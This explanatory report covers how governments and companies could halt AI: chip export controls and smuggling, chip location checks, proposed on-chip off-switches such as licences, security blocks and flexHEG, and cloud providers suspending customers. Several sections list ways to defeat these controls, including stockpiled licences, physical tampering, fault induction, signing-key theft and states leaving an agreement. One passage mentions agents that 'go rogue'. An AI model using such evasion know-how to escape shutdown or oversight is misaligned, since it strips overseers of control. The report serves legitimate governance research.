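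American enforcement relies on licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and occasional checks abroad. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, notes that officials have also secretly put location trackers in some shipments they considered high-risk. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. It was one of the largest cases until then, but it amounted to only 2 to 3 per cent of the estimated value of chips smuggled in 2024. On the same day, President Trump announced that Nvidia could legally sell H200s to China.

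Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee with regret on 3 December 2026 that smugglers appeared to be moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement that Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China this way. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

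Senators from both parties were sceptical. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chair, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, its senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits at the expense of national security and asked why the government had allowed it. Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, wherever the chip ends up, so its assurances are weak evidence that its controls work. But Huang's admission that smuggling happens is more credible, because he had little to gain from making it.

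### Finding a chip after the sale

Chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and Nvidia may not deal with the final buyer at all. Location verification would let officials check where a chip ended up. The version that has attracted the most interest times a signal from a trusted server to the chip and back. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

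d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the round-trip time. A reply within 2 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. Replies to several servers in different places narrow the area further. A slow reply proves much less, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

The method can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The Center for AI Safety puts it at about 50 miles. Either is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, but not which building. A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing, so a regulator could not use this method to check whether a data centre had stopped training a model.

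An early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, judged location checks feasible and fairly cheap to add through software alone. It suggested combining them with a central register of chips. A more detailed CSET assessment in 2026 compared five methods: in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and electronic geolocation. Only in-person inspections and electronic geolocation by timed signals met its requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

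Feldgoise and colleagues then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of inspections and timed signals. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. The comparison covers only detection, and CSET considers it impossible to know how much smuggling either method would deter. Feldgoise told Tavenner that signals have serious limitations and that inspections would be a useful supplement, particularly for following up on suspicious cases.

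Nvidia has started to use tracking on a small scale. It will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, but it has given no start date. Voltgrid News puts the tool's coverage at 100,000 GPUs, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have taken into China in two years. The requirement applies to customers that have chosen to deal openly with Nvidia, who are probably not the worst offenders.

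### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to making such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether advanced AI chips sold abroad have gone to forbidden places. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

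Tim Scott first signalled support for the three chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. They were not yet law in early December, but they have a good chance because the defence bill has passed every year for more than half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version of the Act offered in the House in June, gives the Commerce Secretary a year to bring in the requirements. Companies might satisfy them through site audits, statements from a trusted American company, or timed signals. If a check cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, the final rule may require someone to tell the Commerce Department, but the amendment does not require anyone to turn the chip off.

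The Act also has a clause stating that nothing in it may be read as directing the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would disable a chip that left a permitted area.) This is weaker than a ban on kill switches, which is how the Center for AI Safety, a supporter of the Act, describes it. The clause limits only what the Act directs the Secretary to require, and a separate clause preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws. Nothing in the Act would stop a chipmaker from building an off-switch voluntarily.

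Other clauses make the Act even less suitable for a halt. It does not apply to chips inside the United States, where many of the largest AI data centres are, and it does not direct the Secretary to require hardware changes. The Secretary can also waive its requirements after finding that they burden American competitiveness too heavily, that they conflict with national security interests, and that existing export-control powers have not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips.

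Supporters of stronger controls find the timetable slow. Rehman (2026), a writer with no legal training, compares drafts of the Act in the LessWrong post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and finds that the deadline for the first requirements doubled from 180 days to a year. Better mechanisms could take four years, two for the assessment and two more for the rule. Rehman also points out that the Act allows but does not require the government to record where every exported chip is and who uses it. Such a record could later help to verify a treaty. It may also be the part of the Act that would matter most to someone planning a halt, because an authority would need to find the chips before shutting them down.

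The industry's objections are partly technical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who cosponsored the Act, recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

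Foster has an interest in the bill, but other evidence supports this account. The Center for AI Safety quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and cites working prototypes on H100s. The association may still be right about scale, since a prototype does not show that a system will work reliably across millions of chips in many countries. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises different objections. Its commentary *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that putting the Act into the defence bill has inhibited debate, and the subtitle, "Building an Attack Surface", suggests a fear that tracking systems could give hackers a new way in.

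An early version of Foster's plan, described by Reuters, would have tracked chips and also stopped them from starting up without a valid export licence. The current Act leaves out the second part, but Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect, so the licence would work as an off-switch.

### Denying one country and halting everyone

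The American controls were much easier to carry out than a worldwide halt would be. They required chipmakers to give up one market while the rest of the world went on buying, so Nvidia and TSMC could keep growing. A halt to new supply would take away nearly all their AI business, and companies and governments that now help enforce the rules would try to get around them instead.

A halt would also need a much lower rate of leakage. Feldgoise thinks that smuggling can't be prevented completely and that the aim of enforcement is to break up large operations. That makes sense for slowing a competitor, because one or two extra supercomputers may not be decisive. But a halt on running AI could fail with far fewer chips. The weights of the model Kimi K3 would fill the memory of about 20 H100s. At 32 H100s per copy, which leaves some memory for the calculations, 450,000 of these chips could run about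 14,000 copies.

In one way, though, smuggling figures overstate how easily buyers could get around a supply cut. Smugglers divert chips from a large legal trade. If TSMC stopped making leading AI chips for everyone, smugglers would have no new ones to divert and could only move existing chips around. The Chinese case is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to keep one buyer out of an open market than of how hard it would be to close the market.

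The history of chip export controls also gives little evidence about whether a government would use its power out of caution. The US government loosened its rules in return for a share of the revenue and tightened them again when smuggling became a scandal. Both decisions were about money and rivalry with China, and no official had to choose between reducing the danger of AI and helping American companies succeed.

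The clearest success was in lithography. Without ASML's most advanced machines, Chinese manufacturers remained years behind despite strong government support and plenty of money. But refusing to sell new machines or chips works slowly, because the existing ones keep running.

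## Engineering studies of off-switches built into chips

An off-switch would keep working after a chip is sold, when export controls lose most of their effect. In January 2024 the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) proposed building such controls into the chips, so that governments could change export rules through a software update.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no off-switch exists for AI as a whole. Companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many machines and can't be shut off at a single point. Axios also reports CNAS's view that today's versions of the on-chip technology need hardening, and that countries would have to coordinate to get it into all cutting-edge chips.

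### Permission that runs out

The simplest off-switch, a remote "off" command from an authority, would work only if the command reached the chip. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably get a command to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded, and disconnected from the internet.

Petrie therefore relies on permission that expires. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, like the control that stops a train if the driver lets go. The owner has to stay in touch with the authority to renew a chip's permission. A chip cut off from outside contact loses its permission when it expires, so the authority doesn't have to find it.

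Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give engineers time to restore a broken connection before it caused an accidental halt. Satellite links or hand-carried storage devices would serve as a backup.

### Licences delivered through firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had earlier proposed a licensing scheme for chips already in use. It would need only new firmware, the low-level code that operates a device. Each licence is a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but can't create them.

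When the chip starts up, the firmware checks for a licence that has a valid signature, names that chip and has a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records the number, so that the licence can't be used twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works, and when it reaches zero, the chip stops calculating until it gets another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.75 gigahertz would use up in just under a week.

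The approach was attractive because it could be built quickly. Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, and thought existing chips could support licensing within a year. Nvidia's public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary features: a check that blocks unsigned firmware, protection against returning to older firmware, and memory that outsiders can't easily alter. A hardware version could follow in two to four years.

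More than two years later, off-switches are still a research topic. One difficulty with adding them through firmware is that owners of chips already sold would have to install the update, and anyone planning to misuse a chip has little reason to do so. Petrie suggested that governments could compel owners to install it, or make it a condition of easy approval for future purchases. That would give governments leverage over companies that expect to keep buying chips openly, but hardly any over a smuggler's customers.

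Petrie conceded that the scheme was vulnerable to physical attack, though such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Petrie also considered other classes of attack, including altered or outdated firmware, reused licences, tampering with the meter, theft of a signing key and stockpiling of licences. Stockpiling matters particularly for a halt, because an owner with unused licences could keep running chips after the regulator stopped issuing licences. To counter this, regulators could demand evidence that a chip had used up its old licences before granting new ones.

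### Thousands of small locks

Firmware licensing has a few critical points, and an attacker who defeats one of them may gain the use of the whole chip. Petrie's 2025 design moves the check into the circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Small "security blocks" sit all over the chip, each in charge of some minor but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or routing data in the right direction. Each block works as follows:

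1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a usage licence that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is genuine, adds a set amount to the allowance.
5. Each operation that the block permits reduces the allowance by one.
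6. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls, and the chip can no longer calculate properly.

This stops both training and inference. Because the allowance counts operations, a refusal limits how much more work the chip can do but does not set the date it stops.

The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice. A million chips with a thousand blocks each, taking two licences a day for five years, would get through about 3.7 trillion licences. The number has 128 bits, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁶. (Petrie gives 1 in 10²⁵ after a slip in the multiplication, which makes no practical difference.)

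Petrie estimates that a complete block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Most of the circuitry checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. Ten thousand blocks would need at most 400 million transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so the blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of its area.

Petrie argues that the blocks reverse the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to succeed every time and an attacker only once. An attacker would have to get past a great many blocks without damaging the chip, because a fault in any small part spoils the whole calculation. In the main design, the blocks also contain no secrets to steal, since they need only the authoriser's public key.

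That key is part of the circuit, and nobody can change it after manufacture. This protects it from tampering, but also means that the choice of who can halt a chip is made before the chip exists. The authoriser could later hand its private key to a successor or divide it among the members of a quorum. But a government that became worried about AI in 2032 could not gain a veto over chips made in 2028 unless the existing key holders agreed.

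Petrie mainly considers how to resist a secret project with a budget of about a billion dollars and no state behind it. A more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that possesses the chips and may have helped to make them. The classes of attack include reusing licences, running calculations that avoid the guarded circuits, deliberately inducing faults, physically altering the chip, extracting secrets, sabotaging the supply chain and exploiting weaknesses in the cryptography. Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that could withstand quantum computers and some that use no cryptography, so that one weakness would not unlock everything. Theft or destruction of the signing keys would be a threat from outside the chip.

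The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. That would be enough to stop the training of the largest models, but it is a weak standard for a halt on running them. At 32 H100s per copy, the figure used earlier for Kimi K3, 9,000 unlocked chips could hold about 280 copies.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once designers add protection against induced faults and leaking signals. Makers of smartcards and payment terminals have learned that such protection takes space, power and design effort. Blocks four times as large would still take up only about 2 per cent of an H100, so the space alone is not a serious obstacle. The design effort might be, because the leading chip designers would have to do much of the work. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks would complicate the layout of a chip and that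 a flaw in them could shut out legitimate users. Operators of data centres with no outside connections might also object to sending out about 10 kilobytes of random-looking data that they can't inspect.

### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG, which concentrates the protection in a tamper-proof enclosure that holds each AI chip and a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned the work.

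The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, so it can observe data and instructions passing in either direction. It can sign statements about what the chip has done, such as that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, without revealing anything else about the model. It can also enforce rules. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate system wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor would also block the chip unless it had installed a recent firmware update, perhaps every three months, so withholding updates would act as a slow off-switch. Time-limited operating licences could provide a faster one.

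Depending on the configuration, the power to change the rules could belong to the chip's owner, a single government or a quorum of states. The rules can change after manufacture, unlike a key fixed in a circuit, and they can be more selective. A flexHEG could block large training runs while letting people keep using existing models, which would make a false halt much less disruptive than switching off every chip.

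The guarantee processor could make only limited distinctions. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model looking for weaknesses in a computer system, where the processor can't distinguish a user who intends to repair them from one who intends to exploit them. Rules that stop training when a model becomes too capable would need tests that a developer can't train the model to fail on purpose, and nobody has solved that problem.

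Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. They may lean towards optimism because they invented the proposal. Related products provide some support for their view. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, found four devices on sale with the highest physical-security rating under the American standard for cryptographic equipment. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although someone had broken an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well they would withstand an attack by a state. An enclosure for AI chips would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do.

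Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the two designs, an enclosure and scattered blocks. The enclosure is easier to harden because engineers can concentrate all their defenses on one boundary, but it is a single point of failure. Scattered blocks provide redundancy, but each one is exposed. Nobody has published a measurement of how much an AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a guarantee processor. Ansari suggests using enclosures for agreements between states that distrust each other, and adapting the performance counters already on AI chips for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate.

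Petrie and Aarne consider four ways of adding a flexHEG to AI hardware, and they differ in which chips they could reach.

| Method | Existing chips? | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build it into the chip or its circuit board | No | Slowest | Needs years of work by the chip's designer |
| Add or replace a part later | Yes | Faster | Attackers could separate it from the chip more easily |
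| Update the firmware | Yes | Fast | Limited protection against physical attack |
| Run checking software | Yes | Fast | Can verify work but can't stop an owner from using other software |

A replacement part could be the network card a chip uses to exchange data with other servers. Another manufacturer could make it, so the project would depend less on Nvidia. But someone would have to install it in every server, which again requires the owner's consent or a law.

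Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, because data centres built between 2025 and 2030 may still be running when much more powerful AI arrives. They aimed to add no more than 1 or 2 per cent to a data centre's cost in ordinary circumstances. They thought developers might accept 5 per cent to satisfy regulations, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly supported the idea.

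### How far along the designs are

Ansari examined 20 hardware-level controls in April 2026, a different set from the 20 ways of governing inference in *Beyond Training*. Seven of the controls monitor chips, six verify chip owners' claims, and seven enforce rules. Ansari rated each control on a four-point scale and rated some variants separately.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
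| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Inspections, export controls, closing cloud accounts |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, chip registers |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Off-switches, flexHEG, counting operations on the chip |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Joint control of training runs by several parties |

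Ansari's main finding is that the controls most needed for an international treaty are the least mature. A single country can do a good deal with records that cloud companies already keep. States that don't trust each other would need to count operations on the chip, prove how someone trained a model, and enforce limits in hardware. All three still require research. Physical inspection is an exception because it suits treaties and could start now.

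Joint control, which is rated speculative, would let a single cautious party block a training run, because the run starts only if every required party signs. Engineers are closer to building such a system than governments are to agreeing on who would hold the keys. The mathematics of joint signatures is well understood, but Ansari found no prototype and no settled answer to basic questions such as who should sign, who looks after the keys, and what happens if one party doesn't respond.

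These ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work. He did not survey experts, and he notes that companies or intelligence agencies may have made progress in secret. But Barnett and colleagues also gave in-chip controls a low readiness rating, and Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

Ansari argues that an off-switch doesn't have to be unbreakable. Companies trying to avoid fees or paperwork would mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence checks, which existing techniques can largely address. Well-funded groups without state backing could physically attack some chips. States could defeat the protection on individual chips in specialised laboratories, but could hardly do so on thousands. A more serious danger is that a state could compromise the design or the factory, affecting a whole production run. Against states, Ansari recommends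 making sure that tampering leaves evidence, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and records. This would help catch a government that cheated, but it would not stop the cheating as it happened, which a halt would require.

Ansari cites CNAS's estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls, and that another 4 years would pass before enough chips had them, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Petrie and Aarne allow 1 to 4 years to add the hardware to all leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace older ones, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Both estimates count from when chipmakers start serious work. Even if they had started in April 2025, when Petrie and Aarne published their estimate, enough chips would not have had the controls until around the beginning of 2029 at the earliest, too late for the 2027 target.

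If work starts in December 2026, it would finish in the second half of 2030 at the earliest under Petrie and Aarne's estimate, and in the middle of 2032 at the earliest under CNAS's. The latest date under either is near the end of 2034. Ansari thinks the concentration of chip manufacturing that would make such controls possible might erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. On the pessimistic view, CNAS's fastest schedule would finish just as the opportunity disappeared. All of these dates are too late for the danger that Amodei thought possible within 6 to 12 months.

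Starting to build off-switches into chips also depends on demand, which the Chip Security Act would do little to create. Chipmakers have little reason of their own to add one unless it lets them sell to customers now blocked by export controls.

### Prototypes and tests in 2026

In April 2026 Ansari wrote that neither Petrie's blocks nor flexHEG had "been fabricated or tested against physical attacks". Petrie and Aarne mention an early flexHEG prototype, but it measures a chip's power use and does not control the chip.

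Forzani (2026), at Princeton University, came closer to a working switch. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* presents a switch written in code that describes circuits and tested on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message, and a small module on the chip verifies it and then disables or slows the processor. In tests, the module accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. The check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond on a modern GPU, and the cryptographic part would occupy less than a millionth of the chip's area.

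This is the remote signal that Petrie rejected. It suits a data centre whose operator wants to stop a misbehaving AI system, because an outage doesn't halt everything, but it doesn't suit a chip whose owner wants to avoid the signal. The module also has to store a secret key, unlike the main version of Petrie's blocks. Forzani showed that the logic works as intended and adds very little overhead, but not that it would survive an attack on a finished chip.

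Other researchers at Princeton looked for ways to slow AI down without shutting off the whole chip. Malek designed a circuit that limits how quickly a GPU's cores can use their shared memory in *The AI Kill Switch* (2026). Ma, Forzani and two colleagues built on that work in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) and simulated several such limits on a model of Nvidia's A100.

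A language model first reads the user's prompt and then writes its answer, and the two stages strain different parts of the chip. Ma and Forzani found that cutting a large on-chip memory cache to an eighth of its size slowed the reading stage by about 80 per cent but barely affected the writing stage. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly slowed the writing stage but barely affected reading, so a controller would need both restrictions to slow both stages. The new speed settled within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond. Six ordinary GPU programs, such as scientific and graphics software, generally slowed much less, although one of them also lost speed when the researchers restricted shared memory.

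Ma and Forzani prefer this to a complete shutdown, which they consider too drastic for many threats and a single point of failure. A gentler response would make false halts less harmful. But slowing a model to a fifth of its normal speed does not halt it, and an owner with five times as many chips could make up the difference. The simulations also assume that neither an AI model nor a person can alter the chip's circuits, and they do not specify who sends the command.

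Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, reported in September that Nvidia's Sentry system can quarantine AI agents within milliseconds if they cross security boundaries. Customers have good reason to pay for protection against their own runaway agents, but much less reason to pay for a switch that lets an outside authority stop work they want to continue.

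### Chips without a switch

Even a perfect off-switch would control only the chips that contained it. Nobody can add Petrie's blocks to a finished chip, and firmware or replacement parts reach existing chips only if the owners accept them or their governments can force the owners to.

The deployment estimates understate this gap for a halt on running AI. Petrie and Aarne estimate that new chips would displace old ones in 2.7 to 3.9 years, meaning that the old ones would no longer be useful for developing leading models. They could still run finished models. Petrie cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, every new chip had a switch, and no old chips wore out, chips without a switch would provide only a sixteenth of the total computing power after 40 months, but there would be as many of them as before.

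Chip designers other than Nvidia would also have to adopt the switch, because roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power comes from their chips. American law could require Google, Amazon and AMD to adopt it, but not Huawei, whose chips are a small part of the world's supply but plenty for running copies of a model.

Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state that can make chips could also join an agreement and then gradually withdraw by going back to making chips without the mechanism. They used a simple model to work out when leaving would be unattractive. In their example, a state that leaves has at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race for AI, uncontrolled development carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth no more than about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. At these limits, if defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing,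 leaving is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.01, compared with 1 for staying. A government that thought the risk of catastrophe was 2 per cent would value leaving at 1.10 and would leave. The government least worried about catastrophe therefore has the strongest incentive to leave, unless others can detect its new chips early enough to reduce its chance of winning.

Petrie and colleagues accept that some chips will always remain outside the system. They would rely on inspections, intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers to find them.

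## Cases of cloud and model providers cutting off customers

Cloud companies can already stop the chips they rent out, while off-switches built into chips are years away. If a cloud provider suspends an account, the customer loses access and everything running under the account stops. The provider can also end a single job, such as a training run, without affecting the rest of the account. Either step can halt training or inference.

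A company that hosts its own model has narrower power. It can cut off one customer or withdraw the model from everyone, but customers can switch to a competitor's model or an open-weight one.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. But that system works inside OpenAI, which both gives the order and runs the job. Cutting off a customer can take weeks, because the provider first has to notice a problem and decide that it justifies the lost business.

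### Who owns the chips that others rent

The American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The data cover chips from five makers, including Huawei, but miss some owners. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the others do.

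Some leading AI developers own hardly any of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of them were using in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

| Developer | Compute used (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Nearly all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's |
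| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Nearly all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Any of these providers could stop the work it hosts for a developer, but the developer could move some of that work to its other providers. The provider would also lose a very large customer, since OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. SpaceX now rents chips to Anthropic and Google, although it competes with both.

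Much AI could continue even if the five largest owners all stopped their chips at once. The developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users. If so, the world total is more than 12 million H100 equivalents, and the 29 per cent outside the five owners is more than 3.5 million, about twice what OpenAI was using.

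### Regulating through cloud companies

This concentration led researchers to suggest that cloud companies help regulators, much as banks help governments fight money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposes that cloud companies secure the systems they host, keep records for the government, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules.

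Cloud companies already collect much of the necessary information. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists what they record for billing and fraud detection, including chip type, hours of use, power drawn and network traffic. Heim and colleagues rated monitoring using these records "highly feasible". Software trained on similar data has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

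Each company's records cover only its own customers. A customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others or go to another country, and no cloud provider can see chips that a customer owns. Egan and Heim suggested that providers count each customer's chip-hours and flag totals that approach a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. That would work only if providers also pooled their counts.

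With customer-identification rules, providers would at least know whom they are serving. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report very large clusters. The Commerce Department proposed detailed identification rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order a year later. More recent measures aimed at China include the November 2026 rule on overseas rentals and Nvidia's demand for neoclouds' customer lists. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes another proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department.

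The most important bill in this area, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Commerce Department did not regard cloud services as exports (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Act would let the department require licences for remote access to controlled chips and penalise violations. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to American software hosted online, although the Commerce Department used export law in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two Claude models.

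The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act was still waiting for a vote at the end of July, when the law firm Freshfields gave it a meaningful chance of passing. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the bill leaves the Commerce Department to decide which countries, chips and uses to restrict. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, supports the bill's aim but finds the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. The Act would be of limited use for a worldwide halt because it covers only access by foreign persons, so American customers could go on renting the same chips.

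### Three cut-offs in 2025

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft opened a review. On 25 September, seven weeks after the first report, its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft made the decision itself, citing its policy against mass surveillance of civilians. It relied on its own business records and did not look at the customer's stored data, which supports Heim and colleagues' view that such records can be enough for a provider to act on.

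The delay gave Unit 8200 plenty of warning. According to the Guardian's sources, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft withdrew its services from the unit but continued to serve other parts of the Israeli military.

A second case involved the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, and the Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled his email account. Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending services to the court, but acknowledged that Khan had been disconnected and said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection.

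It remains unclear whether Microsoft, the court or both together decided on the disconnection, and how long it took. The US government imposed the sanctions, and neither Microsoft nor the court could lift them. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package developed with German government support.

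Anthropic's exclusion of Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025 covered far more customers. Anthropic already refused to serve users in China, but companies there could still get access through subsidiaries abroad. The new terms excluded any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or another unsupported country. Anthropic made this decision itself, citing national security. The terms took effect immediately, and the Chinese developer Zhipu quickly offered Claude's users help moving to its own models.

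Some companies also evaded the exclusion. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model provider can close accounts within minutes, but only after it identifies who is using them.

### The Pentagon tests a private veto

In these cases the provider was much more powerful than the customer, or at least had little to fear from it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when the customer is a government.

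American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets alone, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

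The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's leaders, praised Claude's capabilities and called their concerns understandable. But he told them that the Pentagon had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept the new terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

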